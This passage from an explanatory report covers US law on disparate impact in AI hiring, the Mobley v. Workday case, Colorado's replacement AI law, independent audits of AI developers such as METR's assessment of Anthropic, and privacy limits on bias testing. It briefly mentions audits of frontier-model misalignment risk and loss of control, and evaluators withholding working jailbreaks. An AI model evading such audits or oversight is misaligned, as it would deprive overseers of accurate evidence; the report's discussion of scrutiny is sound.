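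The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional because it makes employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so pushes them to make decisions based on race. The office did not declare the statute itself invalid. It reinterpreted disparate impact as a way of detecting practices that are probably intentional discrimination, and made each step harder for plaintiffs:

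- Plaintiffs must allege specific facts from the start showing that the practice itself caused the disparity.
- The employer only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.
- The alternative must work equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the plaintiff loses.

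The change to the employer's defence would help the chain most. The chain would need hardly any evidence that the scores predict performance, because reading CVs is plausibly related to hiring supervisors. The women could still rely on the version with a ratio of 0.89, but the supplier would only have to raise a reasonable doubt about whether that version was as good.

This interpretation is difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power was serious, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination.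 The Court might read Title VII the same way, but *Callais* was not an employment case.

The EEOC has continued in the same direction. In July 2026, the Trump administration moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report their workforce demographics, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). In October, the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also submitted for White House review its proposal to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule.

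Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers that the Justice Department's opinion changes neither Title VII nor court precedent, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims unless the courts rule otherwise. States can enforce their own laws. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which a separate federal act covers.

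Private lawsuits are still a weak substitute for a government investigation, because the EEOC could examine the results for all the chain's applicants without waiting for one of them to suspect the program and pay a lawyer.

### Mobley v. Workday

If Maria did sue, the chain could blame the supplier, and the supplier could reply that it only sells software. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing that defense. Workday sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He claims Workday's tools screened him out because of his race, age and disabilities.

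In 2024, a federal court in Northern California let Mobley's case against Workday proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. Under this theory, an employer who hands part of the hiring decision to a vendor makes the vendor responsible for that part too. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the court partly wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory before federal policy changed.

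On 16 May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants aged 40 or over. Those who wanted to join had to do so by 7 March 2026, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from his lawyers. Workday may later be able to argue that the rejections don't come from a single practice, because employers don't all use the tools in the same way. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a summary of the ruling, notes that some can switch features on or off.

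Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination act doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but the California district court had rejected it in 2017. The argument failed to end the age claim. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing concluded that the order of 6 March 2026 changed very little. A higher court could still accept Workday's argument, which would remove the largest part of the case.

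The latest major ruling came in June 2026. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the court let claims against Workday proceed under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. Workday argued that it couldn't be liable if its customers weren't, but the court disagreed because an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination.

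One plaintiff says Workday's tools can infer asthma or a history of cancer from employment gaps and medical leave patterns. The court also let that claim proceed, although Workday had challenged it only on procedural grounds. The court dismissed a late claim about Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about how Workday hires its own staff.

These rulings decide which claims can continue. The court has not found that Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday could still win at trial. But the case has made it risky for suppliers to assume that only their customers can be sued. Duane Morris advises employers to check the indemnity clauses in their software contracts, which make one company pay for the other's legal losses. Some of these clauses will soon be void in Colorado.

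### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad US law on AI in important decisions in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The state postponed the law until 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The table draws on the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* and the law firm Goodwin's comparison of the two laws, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

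| | 2024 act | SB 26-189, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in a decision | Those whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty, but other discrimination laws apply |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | Not required |
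| Impact assessment | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general | No report |
| Developer's information for deployers | Intended uses, testing, data management and risks | Intended and harmful uses, types of training data, known limits, instructions and important updates |
| Notice before use | Required | Required, with less detail; a prominent public notice is enough |
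| After an unfavourable decision | An explanation and a way to challenge it | An explanation within 30 days and a way to correct wrong data |
| Human review | Part of the appeal, where technically feasible | On request, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Records | Impact assessments and related records | At least three years of records showing compliance |

The 2024 act would have required the chain to look for discrimination before anyone complained, and to tell the attorney general if it found any. The chain would probably have calculated the ratio of 0.72 in its impact assessment. SB 26-189 doesn't require anyone to calculate the ratio. If the program rejects Maria for a job in Colorado, the chain must tell her what part the program played and how to find out which kinds of data it used. She can then ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

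The new law defines human review quite strictly. The reviewer must have training, access to the relevant evidence and the authority to change the decision, and must not simply accept the program's output. Such a review could help Maria if the program misread her CV. It is much less useful against a pattern of bias, because a reviewer who sees only her file can't tell that the program passes fewer women.

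Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That seems very little for a law covering employers, banks, landlords, schools and insurers.

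SB 26-189 is stronger on liability. A court that finds a program caused discrimination under existing state law must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is responsible only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

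### The arguments over Colorado's change

Businesses and the Trump administration had complained that broad state AI laws would slow innovation, and Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes that became SB 26-189. The case for the changes is that the 2024 act required a lot of internal paperwork, while an applicant mainly needs to know that a program was involved and how to challenge the result. Impact assessments can become paperwork for its own sake, as Waldman argued about privacy law.

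Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 act in federal court in April 2026. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the suit relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department moved to intervene. The act did not count it as discrimination when a company used AI solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity. This exception was a weak point for Colorado because opponents could say the state was allowing one kind of group preference while punishing others.

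A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The replacement law removes many of the provisions that xAI challenged in its lawsuit, so some or all of its claims may no longer matter. But the suit was still pending when the new law passed, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the suit could delay the January start.

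EPIC, a privacy and civil rights group, objects that lawmakers removed the safety and testing duties, left individuals unable to sue under the new law, and exempted many industries. Goodwin, by contrast, says the new law reaches more financial and healthcare companies than the old one did. Both have a point. Banks lost their exemption, but most of the new duties don't apply to healthcare providers covered by federal privacy law, except when they hire people or decide on financial assistance. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant for their insurance business.

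Goodwin also expects companies to keep testing voluntarily, because a developer that can't pass its liability to a customer will want proof that it was careful. This is plausible for a large supplier with many customers and good lawyers. The 2024 act would have required testing, but without it a smaller company might skip the test to avoid having a document that shows a ratio of 0.72.

### California and Illinois

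Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They don't require bias testing, but they put pressure on employers to test because a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the result. These rules are separate from California's privacy rules on risk assessments and opting out.

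An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that results in illegal discrimination in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also bans using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to tell people that they use AI. The chain's supplier would therefore need to look at the postcode on each CV as well as the overall ratio. Illinois doesn't require an impact assessment either, so an employer could again discover the problem only when someone sues.

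### Fairer tests or group quotas

The main objection to disparate impact law is that it encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that can't be sure of winning in court may find it safest to equalize outcomes across groups. The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal discrimination because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

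The cost of defending a test adds to the pressure. The EEOC's guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study showing that a test predicts performance. A small employer could easily decide that adjusting its hiring is cheaper than proving its test valid.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that it doesn't require equal results. An employer can keep a test with a large disparity if the test is necessary and nobody can find an equally good alternative, and Title VII says expressly that it doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Civil rights advocates fear that the Justice Department's position will make discrimination harder for Black workers and others to prove, as Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*. This worry is especially serious for software, because a program that copies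 the habits of past managers has no motive to uncover, and the people who bought it may have had good motives.

Software also makes quotas easier. A supplier could lower the cut-off for women until the ratio of their selection rate to men's reached 0.8, without making the program any better at judging them. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. Removing the penalty for employment gaps is different because it applies to everyone, so it also benefits a man who took two years off to care for his father.

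The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it applies much the same reasoning to sex. But it also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can be evidence of discrimination. A chain that found the version with a ratio of 0.89 could therefore still be accused of discrimination whichever version it used. *Ricci* offers a partial solution, because the Court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. The chain would have less legal risk if it compared versions before using any on applicants, and recorded that employment gaps didn't help predict performance.

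The opinion relies on court cases and legal scholarship and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often employers respond with quotas and how often with better tests. The quota argument is strongest where validating a test is expensive and the alternatives are poor, and much weaker where a supplier can find an equally accurate but less discriminatory version by rerunning its training program.

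Bloomberg Government reported in June that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Stopping would be legally risky because rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII and obtain the data needed to calculate the 0.72 themselves, and in California, not having tested could count against the chain.

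## Independent auditors and the standards they apply

If the supplier of the retail chain's screening program reports an impact ratio of 0.89, the chain can't tell whether the supplier also ran five tests that came out worse. An outside auditor can ask to see any such tests. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists other benefits: outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, use methods the developer didn't choose and add expertise.

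An auditor may also accept a developer's evidence but reject the conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and decided that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

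Independent reviews of AI are still unusual. Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

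### From scope to follow-up

The chain could make an outside audit a condition of renewing its contract. The auditor and the supplier would first agree on the scope, meaning which version of the program to examine, for which jobs and which hazards. A narrow scope limits the rest of the audit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

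An auditor checking a hiring program for bias needs access to the program, the applicants' results, the records of earlier tests and the people who ran those tests. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that independent auditors typically get only the public interface that any customer can use. Through that interface, an auditor could change the names on CVs and compare the scores, but couldn't find out whether the supplier had built a fairer version and discarded it.

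Before looking at any results, the auditor sets the criteria, such as a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 at the cut-off the chain uses.

Auditors usually check only a sample of a supplier's records. If the supplier released 40 updates in a year and skipped the bias test on four, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 30% chance of missing all four. The auditor should therefore report the sample size along with the verdict. The supplier may comment on a draft, and the auditor should disclose any resulting changes.

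Auditors can't publish everything. In an article summarised by AISI, its Canadian counterpart recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details such as working jailbreaks or test questions about weapons. Auditors of a hiring program would mainly withhold the applicants' files.

The supplier then fixes what the auditor found, and the auditor tests again. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. An audit report that doesn't identify the version tested will soon be nearly useless.

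### A good process with a bad result

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Auditors who certify a company under the standard check whether it has the required management processes, such as assigning responsibility for risks and reviewing them regularly. The standard doesn't set a minimum impact ratio or a maximum failure rate for any product.

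The supplier could therefore get a certificate for a biased program. It has a written AI policy, a risk owner and a list of hazards that includes the wrongful rejection of women. Its procedure requires a bias test before every release, with a minimum impact ratio of 0.7. The certification auditor finds a signed result for each release, the latest of them 0.72, and passes the supplier because it followed its procedure.

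Another auditor runs the chain's 6,000 applications through the program, also gets 0.72, and fails it for scoring below 0.8. Both auditors did their jobs correctly. But if the chain's managers see only the certificate, they may easily think somebody has checked the program for bias and found none.

A behaviour test has the opposite weakness. A company that keeps no records might score 0.95 this month but wouldn't notice if an update to the underlying model lowered the ratio to 0.72.

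Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates covering model development (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*), but these certificates provide little evidence of what a particular model will do.

Bodkin and colleagues think auditors should also test whether a developer's staff understand their work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so staff may approve work they don't understand. Under the proposal, an auditor would pick an important change and have the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the developer would stop work on that change until they could. The idea is attractive because a signed form or a good test score doesn't show that anyone understands the system, but no major developer is known to have adopted it.

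### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of outside access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff.

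According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic provided information that included measurements from several stages of training, computing use, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Very few outsiders have had comparable access to a leading AI company.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

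Readers can check only the public part of the reasoning, which uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could conclude that progress had hardly sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

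METR also relied on evidence that it couldn't publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. These terms were somewhat better than those for the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, although it redacted nothing from it.

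Anthropic defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers speed up their AI research. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic alone decided what was too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, and supported a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company.

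Even so, the access revealed details that outsiders would otherwise have missed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa says that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

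In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This kind of access makes an auditor a target for attackers, because the auditor knows the developer's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

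### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a voluntary standard and checklist for outside evaluators. Bodkin and colleagues explain that it sets baseline conditions for independence, access and transparency during an evaluation. It covers access to the AI system, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

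AEF-1 could help the chain compare two auditors' working conditions before hiring either. An auditor could meet the standard and still use a poor test, because the standard doesn't specify how to measure every hazard or what result is acceptable.

METR had extensive access at Anthropic, including interviews, which AEF-1 doesn't require. Its work was much weaker on transparency, because readers couldn't see most of the important evidence. An evaluator that insisted on publishing everything would probably have got far less access, so a standard can't easily require both full access and full transparency.

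Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. At the second level and above, auditors would spend months inside a company, examine its safety and security processes as well as its systems, and have the authority to interview staff. METR's engagement was comparable in length but addressed a much narrower question. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

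### Three states' approaches

In 2026, three US states passed laws on outside auditors. They regulate different parts of the process:

| Law | What it does | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | What counts as an accepted standard for an AI audit |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency bring together working groups on standards and procedures for verifiers | The standards themselves |
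| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or doing an AI audit | How well registration will screen out weak auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study licensing for auditors and recommend legislation | Whether the state will license anyone |

Illinois created demand for independent audits by requiring them in its AI safety law, SB 315. The law resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from disclosure to independent verification. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026), the auditor must assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and have technical expertise in frontier model safety.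 The auditor must also explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state and publish a redacted copy with a summary. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

This is mainly a process audit. The developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and that framework. A company with lax thresholds could pass, just as the supplier did with its minimum of 0.7. The audit would still catch a company that promised a test and didn't run it, so it is better than trusting the company's own account.

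California is working on the supply of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. As the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes them, neither law requires developers to commission an audit. The coalition, an advocacy group that helped shape some of these bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

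The laws could complement each other, with Illinois requiring the audits and California defining who is competent to do them. But Illinois developers need auditors by 2028, so California's working groups have little time to help them.

### How far the comparison with accountants holds

Supporters of AI audits often point to financial auditing, which lets investors trust the accounts of companies they can't inspect. But AI auditors lack the kind of detailed, widely accepted rules that accountants have for what a company must report and how. Accountants disagree about difficult cases, but they would rarely produce estimates as far apart as 1.1 and 2.9 from the same records.

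Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of humanity losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that someone could clearly verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Her argument is convincing for such questions, but an auditor can still check simpler claims, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or how many qualified women a program rejected.

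Nine countries and the European Union are trying to develop internationally recognised approaches to evaluation through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Shared methods would make it easier to compare auditors' findings and to notice when an auditor is too generous.

Liability is another difference. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out, as proof that auditors have a lot to lose. But the prospect of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Enron also paid Andersen for consulting, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost the firm more than its audit fee. Congress later restricted such side work and created a public board to inspect the auditors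 of listed companies.

AI auditors don't yet face comparable oversight. The Illinois penalties that Levi and colleagues describe apply to developers, so they give an auditor little direct reason to fear approving a bad safety report. People harmed by a model would also find it hard to sue its auditor, especially if they had never read the report.

The most obvious conflict of interest arises when the audited company pays the auditor. An auditor who fails the company's program may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. In New York City, some employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post the result, which shows how much control a client can have even when the auditor is honest.

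An auditor that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, and it has received access and similar credits from other large AI companies. One team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. That may be the hardest problem, because an evaluator of advanced AI can't do much without a developer's cooperation.

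Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so no company would pay its own assessor. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, which would leave the industry with considerable influence. A state could go further by choosing the auditor and billing the developer. Illinois already allows its emergency management agency to charge developers for the cost of administering the law.

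### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for comprehension audits, and a co-author have argued that governments should require AI developers to use private regulators licensed by the state. The government would decide what the regulators must achieve, and the regulators would verify that developers complied. They could pay for scarce experts and change their tests without waiting for a new law, which helps when a model can solve a test that seemed out of reach a few months earlier. The government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that did poor work. Voluntary evaluators face no such penalty, and developers can stop inviting them.

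The main danger is capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it oversees. If developers can choose their regulator, they have an incentive to pick the most lenient one. There are also few large frontier developers, and a private regulator with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Its staff may hope to work for those clients later. Capture doesn't require bribery, and the people involved might believe they were being reasonable.

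Supporters can reply that ordinary regulators are vulnerable to capture too, and often know less about the technology. The state could reduce the risk by assigning private regulators to developers, limiting how long each could keep the same client, and having someone else repeat a random sample of their tests. The repeat tests matter most, because leniency is otherwise hard to detect. When New York State's auditors rechecked the bias audits that New York City had reviewed, they found many possible violations that the city had missed. A government that licenses private regulators would need enough experts of its own to recheck their tests of AI models.

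## Where privacy, bias testing and safety monitoring conflict

To check whether the retail chain's program treats Black applicants fairly, an auditor has to know which applicants are Black, but European privacy law generally forbids the chain to record that. Training a model with privacy safeguards can also make it less accurate for small groups, and a company can't easily catch people misusing its chatbot without looking at what they write.

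### Europe's exception for sensitive data

The GDPR bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion, unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but job applicants can rarely give it freely. Sex isn't a special category, so the chain can count men and women under the ordinary rules.

The EU's AI Act has a separate exception for finding and correcting bias. It originally covered only developers of high-risk systems, so the supplier could use it but the chain couldn't. The European Union's July 2026 amendment extended it to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk, such as some tools that score applications for public permits. Companies can already rely on it, even though the high-risk duties haven't started. They must meet six conditions:

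1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough.
2. The company technically limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
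5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

The European Commission's draft would have allowed this whenever it was "necessary". In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), Europe's privacy regulators supported a wider exception because undetected bias can harm many people, but wanted to keep the existing standard of "strictly necessary". The Parliament and the member states restored that standard, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

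The digital rights network EDRi still objects that the amendment "weakens or complicates" the safeguards on sensitive data (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026). The six conditions are as strict as before, but many more organisations may now hold lists of people's ethnicity or health problems, and any of those lists could leak.

The conditions also make outside audits difficult. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist, has companies confirm that their cloud storage and testing environments block outsiders from the data. Read literally, the fourth condition would also keep out an independent auditor. The auditor could write the analysis and have the chain run it, but would have to trust the chain's data. If the chain has already deleted the data, nobody can repeat the test.

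The amendment doesn't require deployers to look for bias, and it can't make applicants state their ethnicity. Many may decline, as they did in New York City's audits.

### Guessing race from a surname and address

US lenders have a similar problem because federal law forbids them to discriminate by race but generally bars them from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes the usual solution, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. US regulators used BISG in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank and in several later cases.

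For a surname *s* and a neighbourhood *g*, the probability that a person belongs to race *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of all people of that race who live in the neighbourhood. The sum covers every race.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood has one in 10,000 of the country's Black people and two in 10,000 of its white people. The probability that the applicant is Black is 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2), or 25%. If the neighbourhood instead had six in 10,000 of the country's Black people and one in 10,000 of its white people, the probability would be 80%. A Black person in a mostly white area will therefore often count as white.

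Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, compared such guesses with the race that Florida voters had reported. Their main version, which also used each voter's political party, misclassified 15.1% of voters overall, but 33.5% of Black voters and 47.5% of Asian voters. In the richest neighbourhoods, it misclassified nearly all Black voters.

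Errors like these can change the result of an audit. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a loan, and the lender approves 60% of the Black applicants and 80% of the white applicants. BISG labels 300 of the Black applicants as white and 100 of the white applicants as Black. The table compares what an auditor would find if the errors were unrelated to approval with what the auditor would find if the 300 mislabelled Black applicants were better off and the lender approved 80% of them.

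| | True race | Errors unrelated to approval | Better-off Black applicants mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" applicants approved | 60% | 62.5% | 55% |
| "White" applicants approved | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Random errors make a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appear to pass it, while errors correlated with income exaggerate the disparity.

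Researchers have found that BISG can understate or exaggerate racial gaps in lending. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of small business loans in which BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when researchers estimated race from images, though the image-based estimates are also imperfect. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgages in which BISG exaggerated the gap.

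Auditors can reduce the errors by using the probabilities directly. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being white and a 40% chance of being Black, labelling each with their most likely race counts no Black people, while adding up the probabilities gives 40. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* that a commercial voter file, which essentially used the most likely race, labelled 28.2% fewer North Carolina voters as Black than had reported being Black. Adding up the probabilities would not have removed the whole shortfall, because part of it came from the probabilities themselves.

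*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical correction that reduced the error by up to 84% in a test on party registration. The correction assumes that a surname has no further connection with the outcome once race, location and other recorded details are known. That may be reasonable for a lender whose software never receives the name, but it is riskier for a hiring program that processes whole CVs, because the surname itself might affect the result.

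American lenders now have less reason to run these bias tests. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the federal consumer finance agency has stopped using disparate impact analysis under the main credit discrimination law. But Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that lenders still face disparate impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under several states' laws.

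### Keeping the answers away from the employer

Asking applicants their ethnicity and keeping the answers from the employer is better than guessing. Maria could give her ethnicity to an independent body under a code number. The chain would send that body the code numbers and the program's decisions, and get back only the selection rate for each group.

The independent body could still leak it, so a more secure version splits each answer between two organisations. Maria's answer is 1 if she belongs to the group being counted and 0 if she doesn't. Her browser picks a random number from a very large range, say 5,214, and sends it to the first organisation. It sends the second organisation her answer minus that number, which is −5,213 if her answer is 1. Neither organisation can work out her answer alone. The chain tells both which applicants passed, and each adds up its numbers for those people.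 The sum of the two totals is the number of group members who passed. The method fails if the two organisations secretly combine their records.

Either arrangement would need care in Europe, because the AI Act's exception covers only developers and deployers and doesn't let them share the data. The independent body might therefore have to rely on applicants' explicit consent, which would be more convincing than usual because the employer couldn't see who had refused.

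Totals can also expose people in small groups. If only one applicant belongs to a group, the group's selection rate reveals that person's result. The body could add noise to the counts, but at ε = 1 the error can reach 3. An error of that size hardly matters for a group of 3,000, but it could make five successes in a group of ten look like two or eight.

### Why private training can hurt small groups

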